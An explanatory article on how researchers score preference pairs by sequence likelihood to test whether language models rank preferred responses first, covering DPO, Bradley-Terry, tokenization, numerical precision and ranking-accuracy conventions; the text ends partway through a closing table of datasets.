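# Measuring whether language models rank preferred responses above dispreferred ones by sequence likelihood

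## Language models, preference pairs and the question being asked

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text, including text it did not write. Researchers can therefore take a question with two answers, ask people which answer is better, and check whether the model assigns the higher probability to the answer they chose.

One such case comes from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human choices between chatbot replies, released by the AI company Anthropic. A user asks for fun bath toys for children. One reply lists about twenty items, from bath crayons to storybooks, and breaks off in the middle of the last one. The other takes four sentences to recommend a bath horse, a large waterproof animal that a child can sit on. The rater chose the list. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) computed the probability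 of both replies under Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and found that the bath horse reply was more probable. The natural logarithm of its probability was 423.4 higher, which makes it about 10^184 times as probable as the list.

An entry of this kind is a preference pair: a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a dispreferred response y_l. The label can come from sources other than paid raters. In UltraFeedback, another common dataset, the language model GPT-4 made the judgements. Stanford Human Preferences takes its labels from Reddit, where the preferred comment is the one that was posted later but still received more upvotes. A label records the choice of particular judges, and others might choose differently; many parents, for example, would prefer the bath horse to a list that includes shaving foam and stops mid-phrase.

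### Tokens, prompts and responses

Language models handle text in tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, usually with tens of thousands of entries. Given any stretch of text, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, namely the probability that this token comes next. These probabilities sum to 1, and together they form the next-token distribution. After "the children splashed about in the", a model might give "water" 0.4, "pool" 0.2 and "bath" 0.1, and spread the remaining 0.3 over everything else. (The figures are invented.)

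The prompt is the text the model receives, and the response is the text that follows it. In a chat, the prompt usually contains the whole conversation so far. To produce a response, software draws one token from the next-token distribution, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating until it draws a token that marks the end.

Scoring an existing response uses the same distributions but involves no sampling. The software feeds the prompt and response into the model together and records the probability that the model assigned to each token in the response. The product of these probabilities is the sequence likelihood of the response, π(y|x). The letter π comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers call the system that chooses actions a policy.

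### Base models and tuned models

Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, only to give high probability to whichever token comes next. The resulting base model's probabilities follow what people write, good or bad. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. A base model that receives the bath-toy question may well continue with more questions from parents, because some web pages look like that.

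The next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), keeps the same next-token objective but trains the model on prompts paired with good responses. OpenAI hired a team of 40 contractors for labelling, and its fine-tuning data included demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. After this stage the model answers questions, but it has still seen only responses to imitate, not which of two plausible responses is better.

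Preference training supplies that information. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare responses to the same prompt, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model. This second network reads a prompt and a response and returns one number. The language model then writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more probable. For InstructGPT, the comparisons covered 33,000 prompts and the reinforcement learning used another 31,000. After this training, raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

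Without a constraint, the last step of RLHF would go wrong, because a reward model is reliable only on text like its training data. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, usually the SFT model, as the reference model. The training objective subtracts a penalty that grows as the new model's probabilities move away from those of the reference model, and a setting called β controls how heavy the penalty is. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) adds that the penalty also keeps the model's responses varied and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer.

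The same paper introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which pursues the RLHF objective without a separate reward model and without having the model generate text during training. For each response in a preference pair, DPO compares the likelihood under the model in training with the likelihood under the reference model, which is also the starting point of training. The loss falls when the preferred response has gained more likelihood, relative to the reference model, than the dispreferred one. DPO has no explicit penalty term for moving away from the reference model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the constraint to stay close enters through the reference model's place in the loss.

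Many developers now run these stages in sequence and add another. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes how Olmo 3 Instruct, an open model, was trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the last stage, a rule-based checker replaces the learned reward model, for instance on mathematics problems. Some of a finished chat model's probabilities may therefore come from training that involved no preference labels. Intermediate versions help to separate the effects of each stage. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows OLMo 2 7B through its base, SFT, DPO and final versions, which was possible because the developers had published all four. Anyone can use these releases to score the same preference pair at every stage.

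### The Bradley-Terry model

RLHF and DPO both need an assumption about how the quality of two responses turns into a rater's choice. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It supposes that each response has a hidden score r(x, y), its reward. If two responses to the same prompt have rewards r_1 and r_2, raters prefer the first with probability

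$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Suppose the list of bath toys has a reward of 3 and the bath horse a reward of 1. The difference is 2, so the probability that a rater picks the list is 1 / (1 + e^-2) ≈ 1 / 1.135, or about 0.88. Rewards of 13 and 11 would give the same probability, since only the difference matters. A difference of 0.5 lowers the probability to 0.62, and equal rewards give 0.5.

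If the model holds and each pair has one rater, about 12 labels in 100 will name the response with the lower reward when the true preference is 0.88, and about 38 in 100 will when it is 0.62. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases in most public datasets, which, as Chen and colleagues note, either use a single rater or release only the aggregated verdict. Perfect agreement with the labels is thus a doubtful target for any scoring method. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, trained an 11-billion-parameter model solely to predict which of two summaries human raters had preferred, and it matched the raters on 73.23% of held-out pairs. The shortfall is presumably due partly to the model's errors and partly to disagreement among raters, but the share due to each cannot be determined from this figure.

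The Bradley-Terry formula contains rewards but no likelihoods, so it does not imply that a language model is likely to write a response with a high reward.

### Why people expected likelihood to follow preference

The expectation came from the training methods. Zhao and colleagues built theirs, SLiC-HF, around a loss that compares the two likelihoods in a pair directly:

$$\max\bigl(0,\ \delta - \log \pi(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\bigr)$$

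The loss reaches zero once the log-likelihood of the preferred response exceeds that of the dispreferred one by the margin δ. With δ set to 1, the preferred response must become at least e (about 2.7) times as probable as the dispreferred one. A second term rewards the model for keeping certain target summaries probable, which keeps it close to the SFT model. Chen and colleagues list RAFT, PRO and RRHF as other methods designed to make models rank preferred responses first.

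Rafailov and colleagues described DPO in similar terms, writing that its update "increases the relative log probability of preferred to dispreferred responses". In their analysis, the gradient, which is the direction in which each training step moves the model, has one part that raises the likelihood of y_w and another that lowers the likelihood of y_l. A reader could naturally conclude that a model trained this way will end up giving preferred responses the higher likelihood.

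That conclusion also requires the push to be strong enough. A step in the right direction leaves the order wrong if the initial gap is too wide. For the bath toys, the gap in log-likelihood was 423.4. DPO also measures each response against the reference model, so the loss can fall while the dispreferred response remains more probable. Chen and colleagues tested the common belief and found that most of the preference-tuned models in their study ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly.

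### What else likelihood reflects

There are reasons to doubt that better answers should be more probable, even before any preference training, and the most obvious is length. Each additional token multiplies the sequence likelihood by a number no greater than 1, so a long answer starts at a disadvantage regardless of its quality. Raters, however, often favour longer answers. When Zhao and colleagues trained a summarisation model on human preferences, its average summary grew from about 24 words to about 38. Raters still scored the new summaries higher when the comparison held length fixed, so the gain in quality was not only due to length. But a measure that penalises every token will tend to rank answers differently from raters who like detail.

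A response's probability also depends on its exact wording. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) gives the example of "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents", which describe the same event. A model must divide its probability between them. An answer that makes several points can be worded in a huge number of ways, and each exact string gets a small share of the total. A model could put most of its probability on good advice about bath toys and still give almost none to the particular list in the dataset.

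Stock phrases have the opposite advantage. Another pair in HH-RLHF ends a conversation about VPN services, in which the user has just decided to look up reviews. The preferred reply is a long paragraph on how to compare providers, and the dispreferred reply is "You're welcome." Chen and colleagues report a log-likelihood gap of 457.6 in favour of the dispreferred reply, even wider than the gap for the bath toys. Length explains much of the gap, but "You're welcome" is also a very common way to end a conversation. In a third pair, a user asks whether Austria is a good place for a vacation. The preferred reply is a vague "Possibly" with a request to ask some questions first, and the dispreferred reply merely repeats the user's question. The reference model made the dispreferred reply about 1.3 times as probable as the preferred one.

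Base models are trained to assign probability to common text even when its quality is poor. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population believes. To predict human writing well, a model has to assign substantial probability to statements of that misconception, even though a good assistant should not repeat it in half of its answers.

### Given responses and the model's own

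All of these comparisons use responses that the researcher supplies. The replies in HH-RLHF came from Anthropic's own models, so when Pythia-2.8B scores a pair, it scores two texts that other systems wrote. To illustrate the real gap with invented figures, suppose the list of bath toys has a probability of 10^-300 and the bath horse 10^-116. Pythia would in practice never write either. Training could reverse their order and leave nearly all of the probability where it was, on the other replies the model might give.

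Researchers judge what a model writes by having it answer the prompts and asking a person or another model to compare its answers with a competitor's. The share of comparisons it wins is its win rate. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, for example, had a win rate of about 85% against GPT-3. Machine-learning researchers call a measurement on the model's own output on-policy and a measurement on supplied text off-policy. Off-policy measurements take little effort and are repeatable because the labels already exist. A win rate needs new judgements for every model, and both human and machine judges have biases.

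The two kinds of measurement become more similar when the supplied responses resemble what the model would write. Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO for pairs produced by the reference model, and they treat reusing other people's datasets as a practical compromise. When Zhao and colleagues trained on pairs from other models, the summaries kept getting longer, which they suspected was due to the unfamiliar text. Training converged when they used pairs of the model's own summaries, ordered by a trained ranker. The win rates over human-written summaries were still close, at 82.92% with other models' pairs and 86.21% with the model's own, with the ranker as judge and after they had used it to pick the best checkpoint of the unstable run. Chen and colleagues point to a more extreme possibility, that a model could learn to classify preference pairs very well, and so rank supplied responses correctly,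 without being able to write a good response.

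## Computing the likelihood of a response token by token

The sequence likelihood is a product because of the chain rule of probability. For two events the rule is P(A and B) = P(A) · P(B | A). The probability that a reply begins "Bath crayons", for example, is the probability that it begins with "Bath" times the probability that "crayons" comes next once "Bath" is there. Repeating the step for every further token of a response with n tokens gives

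$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} \pi(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

where y_k is the kth token and y_{<k} stands for all the response tokens before it. Each factor is a token conditional. The formula is exact and does not assume that tokens are independent, since every factor takes the whole preceding text into account.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, write out how a model arrives at each factor. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden representation. Multiplying this list by a matrix gives one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

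$$\text{softmax}(z)_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{v'} e^{z_{v'}}}$$

Software almost never multiplies the resulting probabilities. A 300-token response whose tokens each have probability 0.3 has a likelihood of about 10^-157, and the smallest positive number that the usual 32-bit format can hold is about 10^-45. The product would underflow, meaning that the computer would round it to zero. Both responses in a pair would usually end up at zero, and the comparison would be lost. Adding logarithms avoids this:

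$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \log \pi(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

Taking the logarithm gives the 300-token response a score of about −361, which any format can hold at least roughly. The logarithm is an increasing function, so it doesn't change the order of two responses.

Here are two invented responses of four tokens each, the last token being the marker that ends the response.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | End marker | Whole response |
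|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A, probability | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.072 (product) |
| Response A, logarithm | −0.69 | −1.61 | −0.11 | −0.22 | −2.63 (sum) |
| Response B, probability | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.081 (product) |
| Response B, logarithm | −1.20 | −0.51 | −0.69 | −0.11 | −2.51 (sum) |

B is 1.125 times as probable as A, so its log-likelihood is 0.12 nats higher (a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm). A's cumulative probability is higher than B's after one token but lower after two. After three tokens both have a cumulative probability of 0.09, so the final difference comes entirely from the end marker.

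### The scoring procedure

In code, the calculation takes a few lines. The version below counts positions from zero.

```
prompt_ids   = tokenize(apply_chat_template(prompt))
response_ids = tokenize(response) + [end_marker]
ids          = prompt_ids + response_ids

logits   = model(ids)                  # one row per position
logprobs = log_softmax(logits[:-1])    # drop the last row
targets  = ids[1:]                     # drop the first token

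score = 0
for i in range(len(targets)):
    if i >= len(prompt_ids) - 1:       # skip the prompt
        score += logprobs[i][targets[i]]
```

The chat template in the first line is the fixed text that a chat model expects around each message, such as markers for the start of the user's turn and of the assistant's. The model then returns one row of logits per position. Each row gives the distribution for the next token (row 0 for token 1, row 1 for token 2, and so on), so the code shifts the tokens by one place before it looks up their probabilities. The code drops the last row because it describes what might follow the end marker. The function log_softmax combines the softmax and the logarithm in one operation, which avoids underflow at that stage too. The condition in the loop masks the prompt by leaving its tokens' probabilities out of the sum, though those tokens still influence the response's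 probabilities.

Public training code follows the same pattern. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.algorithms.loss_functions* converts the logits to 32-bit numbers, removes the last position, applies log-softmax and looks up the log-probability of each token after the first. In PyTorch's fine-tuning library torchtune, the corresponding function shifts the labels by one and ignores every position that carries a padding label. It returns the sum of the log-probabilities by default, with an option to divide by length.

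A standard language model can score every token in a supplied response in one pass through the network. The computation at each position can use only that position and earlier ones, so the predicted distribution for the fifth token is the same whether or not the sixth is present. Since all the tokens in a supplied response are known, unlike those in a response the model is still writing, the hardware can compute the distributions for all of them at once.

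The same operation is central to benchmark testing. The research group EleutherAI maintains lm-evaluation-harness, a program that many laboratories use to run benchmarks. Its documentation, *LM Base Class*, describes a scoring function that takes a context and a continuation and returns the summed log-probability of the continuation and whether the model would have produced it by always choosing the most probable token. The documentation recommends that benchmark tasks use this function over the others wherever possible.

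### The end marker and the chat template

If the sum includes the end marker, the likelihood is the probability that the model writes exactly this response and then stops. Otherwise, it is the probability that the model's output starts with these tokens. The likelihood of the reply "You're welcome", from the conversation about VPN services, would then include the probability of every longer reply that opens with the same words.

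Implementations differ on whether to include the end marker in the sum. EasyDeL, a training library, appends it to both completions of every preference pair. When a text has no prompt, lm-evaluation-harness tokenizes it without adding special tokens, so the sum includes no end marker. Leaving it out suits a multiple-choice test, which measures which option the model would begin to write. For a preference pair, including it seems better because the rater judged a finished reply.

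The end marker matters most for replies that stop in an odd place. A model would presumably give a low probability to ending where the list of bath toys breaks off. A probability of 0.001 would lower the list's log-likelihood by 6.9 nats. That is small compared with the gap of hundreds of nats in that pair, but it could easily change which of two short replies ranks higher. There appears to be no published count of how many pairs in the common datasets change order when the marker is left out.

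The chat template raises a similar problem. A tuned model was trained on conversations in one format, so a prompt in a different format is unfamiliar to it. Hugging Face's widely used library for preference training applies the model's chat template automatically if the dataset stores its pairs as conversations, according to the company's *DPO Trainer*. The evaluation program lm-evaluation-harness, by contrast, lets a user run a chat model with no template, and then logs a warning. It logs another if the model comes without a template and the code has to substitute a generic one, which is "very error-prone" according to the warning because models have often been trained on a different format.

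Even the right template can produce the wrong tokens. hamel.dev's *Tokenization Gotchas* compares two programs that build the same prompt for the same model. One joins the pieces as text and tokenizes the result, while the other tokenizes each piece and joins the tokens. The text is identical, but the opening bracket of the user-turn marker becomes token 29961 in the first program and token 518 in the second. If a model trained with one version receives the other, the probabilities of all the response's tokens may shift a little. Nobody seems to have measured how often such shifts change a ranking.

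Comparing a base model with its tuned successor is harder still, because no format suits both equally. The chat template's markers mean little to a base model that has never seen them, and plain text is unusual input for the chat model. A researcher can give both models the same string or give each its usual format. These methods measure slightly different things, so researchers need to state which one they used when they report a score.

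### How the text splits into tokens

Tokenizers usually attach a space to the word that follows it, so " blue" and "blue" are different tokens. If the prompt ends in a space and the response begins without one, the model scores a split that was rare in its training text. The lm-evaluation-harness instructions therefore call for the space at the start of the continuation, and Hugging Face's plain-text examples put it there too. In multiple-choice tests where the answer is a single letter, the treatment of this space can change which model scores highest.

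Tokens can also merge across the boundary between prompt and response. Suppose a prompt ends with "bath" and the response begins with "tub". If the text is tokenized as a whole, "bathtub" might be a single token, leaving no token boundary between the prompt and the response. Tokenizing the two parts separately preserves the boundary but produces a token sequence that is rare in the training data. Chat templates mostly avoid this problem because they put a special marker between the user's message and the reply, and tokenizers do not merge ordinary text with special markers.

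The same string can be tokenized in many ways. The word "bath" may be one token, but the vocabulary also contains shorter pieces, so the model could write it as "b" and "ath" or as "ba" and "th". The number of possible tokenizations grows exponentially with the length of the text. The probability of a string is the sum of the probabilities of all its tokenizations, but the scoring procedure uses only the one that the tokenizer produces, known as the canonical tokenization.

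*You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* (2021) argued for summing the likelihood over all tokenisations of a text, because the sum better reflects what the model can do. The paper estimated the sum by sampling, since there are far too many terms to add up. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) later proved that the exact calculation is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a difficult logic puzzle. An efficient general method is therefore very unlikely to exist.

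The omitted terms are usually small. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) estimated the full sum for a range of models and datasets and compared it with the default score. In most cases the two log-likelihoods differed by no more than 0.5%, but the difference was larger for text with long, complex words. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* similarly found that the canonical tokenization accounts for nearly all of a string's probability in Gemma, Llama 2 and Mamba.

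Half a percent of a log-likelihood of −361 is about 1.8 nats. The correction can only raise a score, because it adds terms to a sum, so it raises both responses' scores and partly cancels in the comparison. It would not reverse a gap of hundreds of nats, but it could reverse the gap of 0.26 nats in the pair about a vacation in Austria. With a gap that small, a response full of chemical names or long compound words could swap ranks with a plainer one.

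A softmax never returns exactly zero, so a model assigns a little probability to every non-canonical tokenization, meaning one the tokenizer would not produce. As a result, the probabilities of all strings' canonical tokenizations can add up to less than 1. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) proposes conditioning the model on producing only canonical tokenizations, which would make these probabilities sum to 1 again.

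The 2021 paper found that a word that reappears in a document is much harder to predict if it is tokenized differently from before. In the Austria pair, the reply that echoes the user's question presumably owes part of its high likelihood to copying, and it would lose some of that advantage if its first words happened to be split differently.

### Truncation

Models and training programs have a maximum length, and text beyond it is cut off. By default, Hugging Face's trainer keeps only the first 1,024 tokens of the prompt and response combined. If the prompt is 900 tokens long, only the first 124 tokens of each response count. A long response then loses most of its negative log-probabilities, including the one for its end marker, so its score rises. A response short enough to fit keeps its full sum. Truncation therefore favours long responses, whereas length usually lowers likelihood. If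 the prompt alone exceeds the limit, no response tokens remain to compare. The trainer's limit exists to save memory, and users can switch it off.

When a whole document is too long for the model's context, lm-evaluation-harness splits it into chunks so that no tokens are lost. In the documentation's example, a model with room for four tokens scores a ten-token text in three passes. The last pass scores only the two remaining tokens and fills the rest of the context with earlier ones, so each token counts exactly once.

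### Numerical precision

Most models run in 16-bit formats, which take half the memory of 32-bit numbers and keep fewer digits. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) compares the two common ones. BF16 has a relative rounding error of up to 2^-8 (about 0.4%) and FP16 of up to 2^-11 (about 0.05%), but BF16 can represent much larger and smaller numbers. Near −361, the total log-probability of the 300-token response above, BF16 can represent only even integers, so adding up the log-probabilities in that format would lose all gaps smaller than 2 nats.

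Converting the logits to 32 bits before the log-softmax, as NVIDIA's code does, prevents this last error, but it cannot recover digits that the network's earlier layers dropped. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* tested two standard, mathematically equivalent programs for attention, the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones. In 32-bit arithmetic, all their logits agreed to within 0.0001. In BF16, the largest logit difference averaged 2.08, and the most probable next token changed on 8.0% of prompts.

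Smaller differences arise between the programs that train a model and those that generate text with it. *Relax* (2026) compared the log-probabilities from two such programs for Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. The absolute difference was 0.0122 in BF16 and 0.0016 in FP16. If 0.0122 is typical of a single token, the errors over 300 tokens would add up to roughly 0.2 nats if their signs are random and 3.7 nats if they all have the same sign. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) compared both single tokens and whole responses, and also found that FP16 brought the two programs' results much closer together.

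Pythia-70M, a small relative of the model that scored the bath toys, is an extreme case. *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that this model's logits are close to 1,000, where BF16 values are about 8 apart. Many tokens therefore receive the same logit, and their order is lost. In BF16, the average loss per token rose from 4.55 to 6.68 nats. With the weights still in BF16 but the arithmetic done in 32 bits, the loss was 4.56, so nearly all of the increase came from the arithmetic. Pythia-2.8B may behave quite differently.

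Higher numerical precision gives more accurate results, but they may not match published ones. *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models* (2026) ran models on AMD hardware and tried to match reference results in BF16. Switching to 32 bits brought one model, Jais, much closer to the reference. In another comparison, it raised the squared error of the logits by 10.7%, though the final probabilities came slightly closer. The paper concludes that higher precision is not a safe default for matching a BF16 reference. Copying the original format and hardware is a better way to reproduce a published ranking. Scoring the pairs again in 32 bits and counting how many change order can help show whether the ranking is sound.

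### Interfaces that hide the probabilities

Computing a response's likelihood requires access to the logits, or at least to the log-probabilities of text that the user supplies. Anyone can get these from a model with published weights, but for a model behind a web interface, access depends on what the provider returns. NVIDIA's *Evaluate LLMs Using Log-Probabilities* lists as requirements a completions endpoint, which continues raw text, and support for the `logprobs` and `echo` settings. `logprobs` returns log-probabilities, and `echo` returns the submitted text along with the continuation. The user can then submit the prompt and response as one text and read off the response's log-probabilities. The user also needs the model's tokenizer to find where the response begins.

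Researchers cannot use the standard procedure to compute the share of correctly ranked pairs for a model available only through a chat endpoint. The endpoint wraps the messages in its own template, and any log-probabilities it returns belong to the reply the model has just written rather than to a response the researcher supplies. Researchers can then only judge the model's own answers. The models in the study by Chen and colleagues all had open weights.

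### Models that reason before answering

Many recent models write a reasoning text before the answer. The pairs in a preference dataset contain no such text, only the two answers. Let z be a possible reasoning text. The probability that the model ends up giving answer y is then

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} \pi(z \mid x)\, \pi(y \mid x, z)$$

*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) distinguishes this sum from π(y|x), the probability of the answer directly after the prompt, with no reasoning in between. The ordinary scoring procedure can still compute π(y|x), but users rarely see the model answer without reasoning, and the two quantities may rank a pair of responses differently.

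There are too many possible reasoning texts to sum over, so the sum has to be estimated. The obvious method is to let the model write several reasoning texts, score the answer after each, and average the probabilities. One text is not enough. Suppose the model follows one line of reasoning 60% of the time, after which answer A has probability 0.9 and answer B has 0.05. The other 40% of the time, it follows a line that gives A 0.01 and B 0.95. Overall, A has probability 0.544 and B has 0.41, but a researcher who sampled only the second line would wrongly conclude that the model strongly favours B. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) makes the same point about answers in mathematics and programming, and combines several sampled texts to find an answer they jointly support.

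Another weakness of scoring an answer after a reasoning text is that, when the text argues at length for one answer, the likelihood mostly reflects that argument. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) demonstrated this with models that take both images and text. On 200 problems from MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about pictures, the models reasoned and answered in repeated rounds, with everything from earlier rounds still in context. The first answer had a log-probability clearly below zero, but from the second round on it was close to zero, which means near-certainty. On another set of questions, reasoning texts that mentioned the predicted answer more often tended to come with higher confidence, even when the answer was wrong.

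The estimate is even harder for full-length replies. Nearly every sampled reasoning text will lead to a reply other than the one in the dataset, and the rare texts that do lead to it contribute most of the sum. A small sample will usually miss them and underestimate the likelihood. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) studies an easier version, in which the answers are labels, such as the final result of a problem, so many wordings count as one answer. The definition still sums over every way the reasoning might continue.

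### Diffusion language models

A masked diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order rather than left to right. At each step, the network gives a distribution for every remaining blank, based on the tokens already in place. Because the same response can be produced in many orders, its exact likelihood is a sum over all of them. *See Every Block Once* (2026) puts the number of orders at about L! for a text of L tokens. For 20 tokens, that is 2.4 × 10^18.

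The usual substitute is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. To estimate it, software hides a random fraction t of the response, adds up the log-probabilities of the true tokens in the hidden places, divides the total by t, and averages over many repetitions. In the notation of *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), slightly adapted,

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,\,y_t}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ \text{hidden}} \log p(y_i \mid y_t, x)\right] \le \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

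where y_t is the response with its hidden places blank. The average needs many repetitions to settle. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) found that an accurate estimate took at least 256, against the single pass of an ordinary model. *LLaDA 1.5* (2025) nevertheless put such estimates in the place of log-likelihoods in DPO. Much of its method serves to reduce the random variation that they add to training.

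A bound can rank a pair wrongly even when the bound is estimated perfectly. If two responses have bounds of −40 and −41 and true log-likelihoods of −39 and −38, the first has the higher bound but the lower likelihood. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs* considers the bound tight enough in practice, citing earlier work on evaluation and training. The accuracy of a ranking, though, depends on whether the bound falls short by a similar amount for both responses.

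Turok, Schiff and colleagues (2026), in *DUEL*, give an exact alternative for many of these models. The leading masked diffusion models choose which blank to fill by a fixed rule, such as taking the one where the network is most confident, rather than at random. Under a fixed rule, only one order can lead to a given text, so every other term in the sum is zero. To find the likelihood, one applies the rule to choose a blank, records the log-probability of the true token there, fills in that token, and repeats until no blanks remain. This takes one network pass per step, up to one per token, so it is slower than computing the bound on long texts.

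Scoring with the exact likelihood instead of the evidence lower bound (ELBO) changes which answers rank first. Turok and colleagues ran LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, on six multiple-choice tests and picked the answer with the highest score. The ELBO gave an average accuracy of 54.3%. The exact likelihood gave 56.8% when the model filled the blank it was most confident about first, and 58.5% when it filled blanks from left to right. The largest difference was on reading comprehension questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, where left-to-right scoring raised accuracy from 55.4% to 65.1%. Some of the improvement may come from the filling order rather than from replacing the ELBO, because the ELBO assumes a random order. The tests also had fairly long answers, averaging about 18 tokens or more, and order matters little for very short answers.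 Responses in preference pairs are mostly longer than the answers in these tests.

The exact method fails if the model randomly chooses which blanks to fill or revises tokens it has already filled in. For such models, the sum over orders does not reduce to one term, and the bound is still the usual substitute. Where the method does work, the likelihood depends on both the network and the filling rule, so changing the rule may reverse how the same network ranks a preference pair.

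## Turning two likelihoods into an accuracy score

Scoring a preference pair produces two log-likelihoods, and ranking accuracy uses only their order. Chen and colleagues define it for a single pair as

$$\mathcal{R}(x, y_w, y_l; \pi) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \pi(y_w \mid x) \ge \pi(y_l \mid x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The ranking accuracy on a dataset is the share of its pairs that the model ranks correctly, so a model that ranks 530 pairs out of 1,000 correctly has an accuracy of 53%. If several people judged a pair, y_w is the response that the majority preferred. Chen and colleagues use ranking accuracy to study what preference training does, and state that they do not advocate it as a measure of a model's quality.

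### Equal likelihoods

Because of the ≥ sign, a model gets full credit for a pair when the two likelihoods are equal. Razin and colleagues, who define accuracy for reward models rather than raw likelihoods, give half credit for ties. A scorer that gave every response the same score would get 100% under the first convention and 50% under the second. Half credit seems the better default because it matches the average accuracy of random guessing.

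The choice between > and ≥ hardly matters if the arithmetic is careful, because two sums of several hundred logarithms are almost never equal. But a program that multiplies raw probabilities will underflow to zero on most long responses, and ≥ counts every pair of zeros as correct. The same happens if the prompt fills the length limit and leaves no response tokens to score. Researchers can expose such faults by reporting the number of exact ties.

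### Pairs on which the raters tie

Human judgements can also tie. Several people judged each pair in the AlpacaFarm cross-annotations, and they split evenly on some pairs. Chen and colleagues leave these pairs out of their main results and include them in a separate table. There, a model ranks a tied pair correctly if the two likelihoods it assigns differ by less than 0.01.

Read literally, this rule would count almost any tied pair of long responses as correct. A response of 20 tokens with an average probability of 0.3 has a likelihood of about 3 × 10^-11, and two numbers of that size always differ by less than 0.01. Including the ties should therefore have raised the scores, but the scores without length correction fell, with GPT-2 going from 40.2% to 34.8%. For every model listed, the score with ties is 0.86 or 0.87 times the score without them, roughly what we would expect if 13 or 14%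 of the pairs were tied and nearly all of those counted as incorrect. If they had all counted as correct, GPT-2 would have scored about 48%.

A likely explanation is that the code compared log-likelihoods. If two log-likelihoods differ by 0.01, one response is only 1% more probable than the other, and long responses are rarely that close. This explanation is inferred from the published numbers, and it doesn't account for the length-normalised scores. GPT-2's length-normalised score fell from 50.2% to 32.2%, but counting every tied pair as wrong would have lowered it only to about 43%.

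A strict tie rule also lowers the accuracy expected from random guessing. If 13.5% of pairs are tied and all of them count as wrong, that accuracy is about 43% rather than 50%.

### More than two responses

UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt. For datasets like this, Chen and colleagues give a model credit only if it ranks all the responses in the same order as the labels. Four responses can be ordered in 24 ways, so a random order is right about 4.2% of the time. For three responses, the chance level is 16.7%.

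This exact-match rule is much stricter than counting correctly ordered pairs. If the labels give the order A, B, C, D and the model gives A, C, B, D, the model has five of the six pairs right but scores zero. Scores below 60% on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF therefore aren't comparable, even though the summary that most models stay under 60% covers both. All the models in the study scored below 4.2% on UltraFeedback.

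The rule also assumes that the labels rank the responses without ties. When two responses have equal ratings, someone has to break the tie, and the model's score depends partly on how. One could instead score the six pairs separately and leave out those with equal ratings, which would make the result comparable with results on other datasets.

### What the labels record

An accuracy of 55% means agreement with a particular set of judgements, and the common datasets obtained theirs in very different ways.

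Crowdworkers created HH-RLHF by chatting with Anthropic's models. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), they saw two replies at each turn and picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. In a separate part of the dataset, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one. Chen and colleagues describe their version as the helpful set.

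The interface also recorded how strongly the worker preferred the chosen reply. Anthropic dropped the comparisons with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally, so the dataset contains no ties. It did not select workers by how well they agreed with others, and when it checked afterwards, they agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time. It also did not expect workers to check facts in depth, and they often preferred replies with web addresses that did not work.

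In Stanford Human Preferences, the preferred Reddit comment received more votes than the other despite having less time to collect them, which is better evidence that readers liked it than a higher total alone. But readers did not compare the two comments side by side, and they may upvote a joke as readily as a useful answer. StackExchange Preferences uses both upvotes and whether an answer was selected as the solution.

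| Dataset | Who wrote the responses | What decides the label | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic's models | One crowdworker's choice | 50% |
| UltraFeedback | Four models from a larger pool | GPT-4's ratings | 4.2% (exact match) |
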